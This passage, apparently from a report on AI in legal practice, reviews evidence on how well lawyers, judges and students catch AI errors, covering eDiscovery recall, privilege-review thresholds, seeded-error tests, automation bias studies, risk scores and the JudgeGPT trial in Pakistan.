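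Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that the two figures in the Redgrave study measure different things. A document selected by the active learning software counted only if a junior reviewer also marked it relevant, while the language model's selections needed no such approval. When both needed a junior reviewer's approval, recall was 64% for active learning and 59.5% for the language model. Without that requirement, recall was 97.2% for active learning and 88% for the language model, although the active learning software had by then selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in defending their own method, but they used Redgrave's data.

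The junior reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and he rejected 61% of those they had accepted. Such disagreement is common, and Cormack and Grossman cite a study in which even one expert was inconsistent when judging the same documents at different times. A recall figure therefore measures agreement with a particular person, and competent lawyers would disagree about some of the "missed" documents.

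### Escalation thresholds in privilege review

Before handing documents to the other side, lawyers remove privileged ones, such as confidential legal advice. If they miss one, the other side may read it, and the client may lose the right to keep it confidential. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) simulated this work on 5,000 synthetic documents that two attorneys had labelled. A GPT-4o agent classified each document ten times. If its answers disagreed by more than a set threshold, it sent the document to an attorney.

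| Uncertainty threshold | Documents sent to an attorney | Privileged documents wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| No attorney review | 0% | 8.3% |
| 0.7 | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 23.7% | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 47.9% | 1.7% |
| Attorney reviews everything | 100% | 0.4% |

The uncertainty scores were useful. Sending the most uncertain 12.4% of documents to an attorney reduced the error rate by 3.2 percentage points, while adding the least uncertain 52.1% reduced it by only 1.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the system would wrongly clear 320 of 10,000 privileged documents, eight times the 40 that attorneys would wrongly clear in a full manual review. Sinha and colleagues go too far when they describe these risks as comparable.

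The exact percentages are also doubtful. The paper defines the error rate as the share of privileged documents wrongly cleared, yet it reports recall of 74% without attorney review. If that means recall of privileged documents, the agent missed 26% of them, not 8.3%. The synthetic documents may also lack the jargon, attachments and long email chains found in real ones. A firm should therefore choose its threshold using its own documents, labeled by its own attorneys.

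### Elusion tests at other gates

Any gate that sends only some AI outputs to a person needs a similar test of the rest. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among unreviewed answers:

*p*(1 − *R*) ÷ (1 − *b*)

Here *p* is the share of all answers that are wrong, *R* is the share of wrong answers sent to review, and *b* is the share of all answers sent to review. In the earlier example of 1,000 contract questions, routing by good risk scores sent 20% of the answers and 80% of the errors to review, so the error rate among the unreviewed answers was 0.05 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%. The firm can estimate *R* using the same random sample of unreviewed answers that it uses to test the model's calibration.

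The acceptable rate depends on the work. A litigation team that finds 96% of the relevant emails has probably done well, because many of the missing ones repeat what it already has. A patent search with the same recall could still miss the Japanese headlamp document, which is enough on its own to defeat the claim.

### Seeded errors

To measure how well reviewers catch errors, a firm can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real outputs they review. If reviewers catch 38 of 50, their estimated catch rate is 76%, with a 95% range of about 63% to 86%. Sampling the unreviewed outputs doesn't measure this rate.

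The firm can then estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose they caught 76 real errors during the test. At a catch rate of 76%, the work contained about 100 real errors, so they missed about 24. Across the range of plausible catch rates, the estimate runs from about 12 to 45 missed errors.

Planting errors to measure the catch rate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. If a firm plants invented citations while its tool mostly misdescribes real cases, the measured catch rate will be too high. Planting several kinds of error and reporting a catch rate for each is better, but it takes more planted errors because small samples give imprecise rates. For example, if reviewers catch 9 of 12 misdescribed cases, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 47% to 91%. To test whether reviewers notice missing sources, the firm can delete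 a known patent from a search report and see whether the attorney finds it.

Reviewers may also check more carefully if they know about the test, so a catch rate from an announced test may not apply to routine work. Seeded errors can help keep reviewers alert, but someone has to keep a list of them and remove every one before release, or the firm could send one to a court.

AI reviewers also need to be tested with planted errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in data taken from published studies and asked a language model to review it. The model caught few of them, although its comments were confidently worded and cited page numbers. Without the planted errors, readers could have mistaken those comments for a careful review.

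### Estimating errors from two reviewers

A firm can also estimate the number of unseen errors without planting any. Suppose two lawyers separately review the same set of briefs. Anna finds 24 errors, Ben finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. Ben found 16 of Anna's 24, which suggests that he catches two-thirds of errors. If his 20 are two-thirds of the total, there are 30:

24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30

Together the two reviewers found 28 different errors (24 + 20 − 16), so about 2 of the estimated 30 remain unseen. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. A related method, Chao's estimator, can help lawyers decide when to stop a document review.

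The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **Anna and Ben work independently.** If Ben sees Anna's list, he will probably find more of the same errors, and the estimate will be too low.
- **The errors are about equally easy to find.** If the briefs contain another 10 errors that neither lawyer could recognise, their lists will be the same and the formula will still give 30. The true total is 40, and 12 remain.
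- **They look for the same things.** If Anna checks quotations while Ben looks for missing cases, they might share only 4 errors, and the formula would give 120.
- **Everything on the lists is an error.** False alarms usually appear on only one list, so they make the estimate too high.

Even if all four hold, the counts are so small that chance alone could make the number of unseen errors anything from none to about nine. The result is most useful as a warning. If two reviewers find many errors but few of the same ones, the briefs probably need another review.

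### Override rates and time per item

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, is as hard to interpret as the 95% acceptance rate in Spain's VioGén system. Suppose one tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and its reviewers correct all of them. Another makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and its reviewers correct 40 but also spoil 10 good outputs. Both checkpoints have an override rate of 5%, but the first lets no errors through, while the second lets through 70, made up of 60 that reviewers missed and 10 that they introduced.

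A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, since the tool may have become worse or the reviewers may have stopped reading. To tell which, the firm has to check a sample of both accepted and changed outputs against the sources.

Time per item is more useful for proving that a review was inadequate than for proving that it was good. Nobody can read a 40-page decision in 20 seconds. But a lawyer can spend an hour on it and still misunderstand the holding, and the recorded time may include breaks when the document was left open. The Redgrave team spent 1,123 hours and still rejected a third of the documents that the expert thought relevant.

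The expert also changed some of his own decisions. According to Cameron, when the researchers showed him the AI's reasoning on 151 documents he had marked irrelevant, he changed 10 to relevant and 6 to borderline. A log would record these 16 changes, but no second expert checked them, so we don't know whether the AI's reasoning corrected his mistakes or led him to make new ones.

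## Do reviewers trust AI too much? The evidence

Researchers who know the right answers can test whether AI advice corrects or misleads reviewers by comparing people who see the advice with people who don't. In these experiments, wrong advice leads reviewers to make some errors they would have avoided on their own. But reviewers also reject good advice, and judges who receive computer-generated risk scores often ignore them.

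### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice. The patent attorney would make one if she accepted that the headlamp's "pitch sensor" measures a slope because the AI's claim chart showed a match. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the AI didn't flag it. For example, the attorney might not look for the Japanese headlamp because it isn't in the search report. Psychologists use these terms for the person's mistakes, while Williams uses them for faults in the AI's draft, such as a fabricated citation or a missing precedent.

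Psychologists have studied both errors in simulated cockpits. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students an automated aid for a flying task. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to announce an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students without an aid. Some also followed its instructions when accurate instruments showed that it was wrong.

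Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and explained both errors by how people divide their attention. Their account runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has several things to do and can't attend fully to all of them.
2. Because the machine is usually right, she checks it less and attends to her other work.
3. For a long time nothing goes wrong, which encourages her to check even less.
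4. When the machine does make a mistake, she either doesn't look at the evidence or looks at it without taking it in.

A lawyer making the final check of an AI tool's work may have the right page of the cited decision open and still not notice that the court refused to extend the deadline. Parasuraman and Manzey found this kind of oversight in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that neither practice nor simply telling people to be careful reliably prevents it.

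If they are right, people will review less attentively when a tool makes one mistake in 200 outputs than when it makes one in five. Their account fits a junior lawyer with 300 summaries to approve by six o'clock very well. It fits less well when a partner spends an afternoon on one brief and is persuaded by a wrong argument, because she paid attention but may not have known enough to see the flaw.

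Accepting an AI's error isn't always a sign of automation bias, because some reviewers would have made the same mistake on their own. If 30 of 100 lawyers misread a statute when they work alone, and 36 of 100 misread it after an AI gives them the wrong reading, the AI's advice accounts for only about 6 of the 36 mistakes. Checking a reliable tool less often can also be sensible, since review takes time and effort. Showing that the AI caused the errors therefore requires a comparison group, which the court records of AI mishaps don't have.

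### What the pooled studies found

Most of the early evidence from professionals comes from medicine. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, mainly to learn about software that advises doctors. In the studies that could be pooled, wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely than no advice did, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 44%. If 20 of 100 doctors would misdiagnose a patient unaided, about 25 would do so after wrong advice.

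Software of this kind usually improved decisions overall, because it was right more often than it was wrong. The 26% figure is now dated, because it comes from programs that raised an alert or marked a suspicious spot on an X-ray and could not write a justification for their mistakes.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. However, it did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

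Suppose a lawyer sorts 80% of contracts correctly, the AI sorts 90%, and the lawyer with the AI's advice sorts 85%. Vaccaro and colleagues would count this as a loss because she did worse than the AI alone, although its advice improved her accuracy. She overruled the AI in some cases where it was right, so the loss shows that she sometimes trusted it too little, not that she trusted it too much.

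When people alone outperformed the AI, adding it tended to help, but when the AI alone outperformed people, the combination tended to do worse than the AI. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creating content. The comparison with people alone matters most to a firm deciding whether to give its lawyers a tool, while the comparison with the AI alone shows whether the lawyers' review adds accuracy. Nearly all of these experiments predate today's models, so the averages are a poor guide to how well a lawyer would do with one now.

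Newer reviews cover language models. Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti reviewed 35 studies in 2025 and found that an AI's explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. Williams cites a synthesis of more than 50 studies on whether people rely appropriately on generative AI.

A 2025 trial with doctors in Pakistan resembles the situation of a lawyer reviewing a flawed draft. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training on AI, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, they planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors who received only correct advice. The 12-point gap overstates the harm done by the errors, because the doctors who saw them also lacked correct advice on those cases. A third group with no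 advice would have separated the two effects.

### Law students and unopposed debt cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured reliance on AI in legal review. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which means winning without a contest. The court is then the only check on the claim. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. Staff at the county's Superior Court receive up to 30,000 requests a year and have about four minutes for each.

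The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them, for example because the creditor had sued too late. It should have awarded a lower amount in 10%, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment. Overworked reviewers can miss many errors even without AI, so the number of missed errors alone can't show how much harm an AI tool does.

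In the trial, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly gave some of the students an AI assistant built on GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and quotations from the file that the student could open on the original page.

The students with the assistant were right more often, by 5.3 percentage points for the average requirement, and about 26% faster. Two of the seven requirements had no defects in any of the cases, so errors on those could only be false alarms. For the other five, the shares of correct decisions were:

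| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the creditor sued in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On four of the five, students with the assistant did slightly better than either the students or the AI alone. People hope for this result from human review, and it differs from the average that Vaccaro and colleagues found. However, Worledge and colleagues did not show that the advantage over the AI alone was statistically significant.

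Most of the gain on the payment date came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that students working alone wrongly objected in about 42 of 204 reviews, and students with the assistant in about 23. Students with the assistant also missed one defect instead of three. Unaided students who couldn't find a date in 55 pages seem to have assumed that it wasn't there, whereas the assistant could point students to the page.

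The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some wrong recommendations. Unaided students tended to do a little better on the same cases, which is how the researchers identified over-reliance. Over-reliance lowered accuracy by less than the correct recommendations raised it. The assistant made only about 100 mistakes in some 1,400 recommendations, spread over seven requirements, which is too few to estimate a precise catch rate for any one requirement.

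The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. Students with the AI assistant caught about 17 of 18 defects, compared with 11 for students without it, but they were right less often than the assistant itself, so they must have overruled some of its correct recommendations. A supervisor who looked only at missed defects would not have noticed this.

Unlike court staff, these students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. With only four minutes, a reviewer might have no time to open the quotations and might accept the recommendation on the screen. She might also catch more with the AI than she would alone, because four minutes isn't long enough to search 55 pages by hand. The researchers think this benefit is possible, but they didn't test the shorter limit. The "right" answers were majority votes of three trained law students, who didn't always agree, so some of the AI's recorded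 mistakes may have been reasonable readings.

### Errors that survived into students' work

*AI-Powered Lawyering* tested students on writing their own legal work, whereas those in the default judgment trial reviewed someone else's paperwork. The researchers gave 127 law students six assignments of the kind that junior lawyers do, such as analysing a complaint or drafting a persuasive letter, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). The students worked with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves real sources), or with no AI. Those using AI had to catch its mistakes as they worked.

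Both tools improved overall quality on four of the six assignments, by about 10 to 28% for o1-preview and 8 to 15% for Vincent AI, mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. The published version, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), reports productivity gains of 50 to 130% on five assignments. A partner reviewing this work would therefore have had more to check, and it would have looked better, without clear evidence that it was more accurate.

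The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports 11 hallucinations in the work of students who used o1-preview and 3 in the work of those who used Vincent AI, about as many as among students who used no AI. If every student completed all six assignments, each group produced about 254 pieces of work, or roughly one hallucination per 23 pieces with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent AI.

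Those hallucinations are escaped errors, because each student could have checked the work before submitting it. But the count doesn't show how good the students were at checking. If o1-preview produced 110 hallucinations and the students removed 99, they caught 90% and submitted 11. They would also have submitted 11 if it produced 12 and they removed one, but they would have caught only 8%. To measure the catch rate, the researchers would have needed to record what the tools produced as well as what the students submitted.

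Both tools date from 2024, so the rates are out of date. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which GPT-4 gave law students large, consistent gains in speed but only slight, uneven gains in quality. That result changed within about a year with newer tools, which is a reason to be careful with any finding tied to a particular model.

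People may check AI output more after encountering an error in it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported verifying AI output more often. The survey relied on students' descriptions of their own habits. Careful students are also more likely to discover a fabrication, so the survey can't show whether the checking or the discovery came first.

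### Patent searchers who lack the vocabulary

Reviewing a patent search depends more on the reviewer's knowledge than on her willingness to check. *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal, 2020) examines what happens when a search tool is given incomplete text. Applicants can choose their own words to describe an invention, and some choose words that make earlier inventions harder to find. A tool that compares texts will then return documents worded like the application, and it may miss the document that defeats the application if that document uses other terms.

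In one experiment, just over 200 business students played the part of patent examiners. The researchers randomly assigned them a machine-learning search tool or a conventional keyword search, and gave some of them advice from an expert. The machine-learning tool was biased towards documents worded like the claims, and its users needed expert knowledge of the field to find the most relevant document.

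A user who didn't know the motorcycle industry's term "glare suppression" would have the same trouble with the 2009 headlamp. Telling her to trust the tool less wouldn't help much, since she wouldn't know what else to type.

This result supports the suspicion, mentioned by the law firm OBWB, that some US examiners rely too heavily on Similarity Search's ranked lists. It doesn't prove that they do, because working examiners know their fields far better than business students do. The tool is also from an earlier generation. A current language model can suggest "glare suppression" itself, although the agents that Wang and colleagues tested still missed about half of the documents that examiners had cited. The experiment didn't measure how often an examiner accepts a false match in a finished claim chart, but the US patent office could easily do so in its planned pilots.

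### Judges and risk scores

Judges have had computer-generated advice for much longer than most lawyers have. Many US courts use risk scores when deciding whether to release someone before trial, how long to sentence them, or whether to grant parole. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, is more like a points table than a chatbot. It uses nine factors, such as age and criminal history, to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again.

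Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on these scores and found no evidence that judges use them as a shortcut. Judges often override the scores, which have had at most modest effects on decisions. In one laboratory study, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did much worse than the algorithm.

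The strongest study in the review is a field trial of 1,891 cases in which judges received the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in some cases but not others. When they had it, they followed it 70% of the time, but they wrongly released and wrongly restricted defendants at rates that did not differ significantly from those in cases without it. The judges would presumably have made many of the same decisions without the recommendation, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how much they trusted it.

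A null result doesn't rule out small effects. If about 30% of defendants in each half of the cases reoffended, the trial could easily have missed a difference of three or four percentage points. The average can also hide errors in both directions if some judges follow bad recommendations and others reject good ones at about the same rate.

Whether an override is wise depends on how good the advice is. A review of six pretrial tools found that the chance of a tool ranking a person who goes on to reoffend above one who doesn't was between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges who ignored the tool in the field trial may have been right to, because an analysis of the trial found that the tool's recommendations alone would have been wrong more often than the judges, and too harsh.

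Overriding a better algorithm would do more harm. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on past bail cases and estimated that following it could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. The judges had released defendants with an estimated 75% risk almost as readily as defendants with a 48% risk. The estimates come from simulations, and nobody knows for certain what the jailed defendants would have done if released. But they suggest that trusting an algorithm too little can do as much harm as trusting it too much.

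Some overrides reflect knowledge the algorithm lacks. In a study of 62 judges, a minority did better than the algorithm, apparently because they gave weight to details such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a poor predictor of risk. In Virginia, judges' departures from an algorithm's recommendations led to longer sentences for Black defendants. A court that records only how often its judges disagree with the software would count all of these overrides as healthy independence.

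The Virginia study also contradicts part of Parasuraman and Manzey's account. The recommendations lost influence over time, but they should have gained it if people check a machine less the longer they use it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that this decline should reassure lawyers who fear automation bias, though they want longer studies. The finding is reassuring about risk scores, but it is much weaker evidence about software that drafts the judge's reasons.

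### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Williams cites a survey of US federal judges in which more than 60% of the 112 respondents reported using at least one AI tool, and 30% reported using AI for legal research. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

The largest experiment took place in Pakistan, where trial judges handle huge caseloads with little help. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built a chatbot called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to about 128,000 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, to three groups. Of these judges, 1,197 received the chatbot and training in using it for judicial work, 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course.

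Courts publish their output by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with different shares of judges who had the chatbot and its training. In the median district, that share was about 20%, and the district resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average. Judges with the chatbot and training didn't report working longer hours. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, and the drop wasn't statistically significant under the stricter tests.

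The gain in output is surprisingly large. If all of it came from the 20% of judges with the tool, each resolved nearly a third more cases, although they opened the chatbot only about once or twice a week. The chatbot may have saved them a lot of time the few times they used it, or they may have passed on what they learned to colleagues. The estimate may also be too high, because it relies on comparisons between districts and on a single year of results after the first training course.

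The appeals matter more for the question of over-reliance because they can reveal errors that a losing party notices, considers important and can afford to challenge. If JudgeGPT had added many invented cases to judgments, the losing parties' lawyers would probably have noticed many of them and the appeal rate should have risen. The trial therefore gives some evidence against a sudden, large increase in obvious mistakes.

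It gives little evidence about errors that nobody notices. In the Georgia murder case, Hannah Payne's own lawyer didn't spot the false citations in the order against her. A precedent the chatbot missed would be harder to spot, and a well-written judgment might persuade a losing party not to appeal even when its reasoning is wrong.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 resolved cases normally lead to an appeal, and the chatbot introduces a serious error into the judgments in 10 others. If one of the losing parties in those 10 cases appeals, appeals rise from 20 to 21. Ordinary differences between districts could easily hide a change that small.

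The appeal rate also depends on which cases a court resolves. If 20 of a court's 1,000 resolved cases are appealed, and the court then resolves 63 more that are so simple nobody appeals, the rate falls to about 19 per 1,000 even though no judgment has improved. This could offset a small increase in appeals caused by new errors. The trial also covers only appeals heard within the district courts. It will take years to find out whether High Courts reverse the judgments.

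As another test of quality, the researchers asked a GPT model to compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. It chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers' combined judgement agreed with the model about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. But the criteria were clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. A reader can judge these from the text without discovering that a cited decision held the opposite or that the judgment left out a witness.

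The chat records show more directly how much the judges delegated. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the point and wanted help with wording it. In another fifth, the judge asked the chatbot for something close to the decision, such as the right outcome, the reasons for it, or an order written with little input. Oracle use could occur in this last group. The records don't show what the judges did with the answers, so they can't be used to distinguish a judge who tested her own view against the chatbot's from one who copied the chatbot's.

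### Why the findings differ

A judge can ignore a risk score without adding to her work, because she has to make the decision anyway. But if she rejects a draft judgment, she has to write one herself. That gives her a reason to accept the draft even if she doesn't especially trust computers.

Prose can also persuade reviewers by giving reasons and citing authorities, which take time to check. A risk score of 4 out of 6 offers neither. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One had asked a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool gave a plausible answer but misdescribed the case it cited.

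The people in these studies also had different amounts at stake. A judge may face press coverage if someone she releases commits a violent crime, while the students in the Los Angeles trial received a $100 gift card and dinner. Higher stakes should encourage checking, although they could also lead a judge to follow the risk score so that she can blame it later. The frequent overrides suggest that most judges don't do this.

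**Experience** helps if it has given the reviewer relevant knowledge that the tool lacks. Judges have usually made many bail decisions before they see a score, so they can compare it with their own view. A law student who learned the rules for default judgments that morning has less knowledge to draw on. But the 62 judges in the bail study were all experienced, and only some improved on the algorithm. Seniority alone is therefore a weak basis for assigning reviewers. A partner who has never handled an employment case may be worse at checking the deadline argument than a junior lawyer who has handled ten.

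**Workload** probably also explains part of the difference. A risk score doesn't make a bail hearing much shorter, so a busy judge gains little by deferring to it, whereas a drafting tool can save an hour. Judges in the Pakistani trial decided an average of 115 cases a month before it began, and the tool's main attraction was speed. Parasuraman and Manzey would expect attention to slip under these conditions, but the trial included no planted errors to test whether it did.

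Researchers also can't detect over-reliance unless they know the right answer. In the Los Angeles trial, three people had reviewed each case beforehand. In bail cases, researchers can see whether a released defendant was arrested again, but they never learn what a jailed defendant would have done. For most judgments and briefs, nobody has prepared a correct version to compare them with. Finding no sign of over-reliance is therefore weaker evidence in a working court than in an experiment with known answers.

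Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. The Pakistani researchers already have about 4,000 opinions that participating judges wrote before and after the training. Lawyers who didn't know which judges had used JudgeGPT could take a random sample, look up every cited decision, and check whether it supports the point it is cited for. This would show whether the judges with the chatbot had more false or misdescribed citations, which the appeal rate doesn't measure.

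## Ways to make reviewers check, and how they tested

Several proposals for better review change the order of work so that reviewers form their own view before reading the AI's output. For example, if an employee's lawyer decides whether a claim was late before she reads an AI tool's three pages on the question, any disagreement between her answer and the tool's will show her where to look. If she reads the pages first, she may never form a view of her own.

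### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people check an AI's suggestions. Their 199 participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to give their own answer before the AI's suggestion appeared, while others had to wait for it or click to see it. These groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking.

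In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the tool's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step took no more time, but it seems to have replaced some over-reliance on the tool with under-reliance.

Answering before consulting an AI doesn't stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people one hard question each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and an invented language. Everyone answered alone, then questioned a chatbot that they knew was right most of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the chatbot's 75%. When the chatbot was wrong, people still moved towards its answer, about half as far (in log-odds) as when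 it was right.

Because all participants answered first, the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without that step. They were also only 55% accurate, barely better than chance, so most of them had little reason to defend their first answer, while an employment lawyer would have more.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on the same subjects and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. A lawyer could make the same mistake by confirming that four of the five deadline cases exist and worrying less about the fifth. Starting with the case the argument depends on would be safer.

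About 74% of the freelancers' final answers were right, roughly the same as the AI's. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing any AI answers, averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 people who had the AI's answers, and two others did worse than nearly everyone. Ten people are too few to rank the methods, but the result is a reason to have some reviewers research the question without seeing the draft.

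### Arguments for the other side

Half of the people in the first experiment also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the chatbot. They did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, though this result came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Overall, they scored 73% against the others' 69%, a difference that could be chance, and their probability estimates were less accurate.

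Showing the reviewer an opposing argument is still worth trying in litigation, where the other side will write one anyway. A firm representing an employee, for example, could have its tool draft the employer's best reply and show it to the reviewer next to the employee's brief. The reviewer would have twice as much to read, though, and both drafts could omit the same case.

Giving reviewers a list of questions to investigate seems less useful. Freelancers who received a list from GPT-4 with each answer scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without one. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A checklist from an experienced lawyer might work better than one from the model under review.

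### The Minnesota trial

Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz predicted that law students who drafted with AI and checked the work afterwards would understand the law less well. They tested this on about 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026).

The students did four tasks in a row, which a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper describes in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*:

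1. They had 75 minutes to read five legal sources and write a memo on the rule they set out. The subject was servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that stay with an object when its owner sells it. Half of the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half used no AI.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. They had an hour to write a second memo, which applied the rule to a client's situation. Nobody could use AI, but the students could consult their first memo.
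4. They had 20 minutes to revise the second memo, and everyone used Gemini.

In the first task, the researchers told the AI group to ask Gemini for a draft of the rule, read the sources themselves, check the draft against them and ask follow-up questions. Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the researchers meant these steps to copy how a junior lawyer should use a commercial research tool.

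The first memos were 50 to 70% better with AI, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The AI group finished in about 61 minutes instead of 69. The two groups scored almost the same on the multiple-choice questions, averaging 3.86 and 3.88 out of six, according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. The students who had used AI then wrote better second memos without it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

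That advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of each student's first memo. Schwarcz concludes that AI helped the students understand the rule, and that lawyers who use it this way may also do better in oral argument. But the two groups scored the same when they answered from memory. The AI group may have done better on the second memo only because it had better notes to consult, and notes would help a lawyer less when answering a judge's questions than when working at her desk.

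A reader of Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for students to absorb the sources unaided. Schwarcz replied that the sources were only 12 pages long, that the researchers had tested the time limit beforehand, and that students were paid to do well. He acknowledged that nobody knew how the students had divided their time between reading and writing. With a whole day, the students without AI might have caught up.

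In the last task, weak memos improved when students revised them with AI, but strong memos tended to get worse. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports that the lowest scorers gained nearly two points and the highest lost up to eight. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted small wording changes that made their analysis less precise, and didn't notice the problem because they already knew what they had meant.

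He describes this explanation as speculation, and luck in grading could also explain the change. Grading is never perfectly consistent, so memos that scored high partly by luck would probably score lower the second time, and unlucky ones would probably score higher. The trial had no group that revised without AI, which would have shown how much of the change was due to luck.

If Schwarcz is right, the result weakens the case for having reviewers write their own answer before using AI. The strong students had already spent an hour writing their own analysis, and they still let the AI make it worse. A firm could require the lawyer to accept or reject each AI edit separately, and ban AI edits in the last hour before filing. Both rules would take little effort, though the trial didn't test either.

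The trial also didn't measure how well students check. The researchers planted no errors, so there is no catch rate, and they supplied all the sources, so students never had to notice a missing one.

### Explanations

An explanation is most useful when it makes an answer quicker to check. In experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023, people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made it easy to see whether the AI's route worked. Similarly, if an AI tool wrongly states in a legal brief that the court extended a deadline, a link to the page where the court refused lets the lawyer catch the error quickly. If the tool only asserts that the court allowed the extension, the lawyer still has to find that page.

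Explanations that don't make checking easier can simply make advice more persuasive. In an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people accepted AI advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but were no more accurate (cited in Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*).

In their own study, 48 Americans without legal training granted or denied parole to fictional candidates based on real criminal records. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated the AI, and its recommendations were right only half the time.

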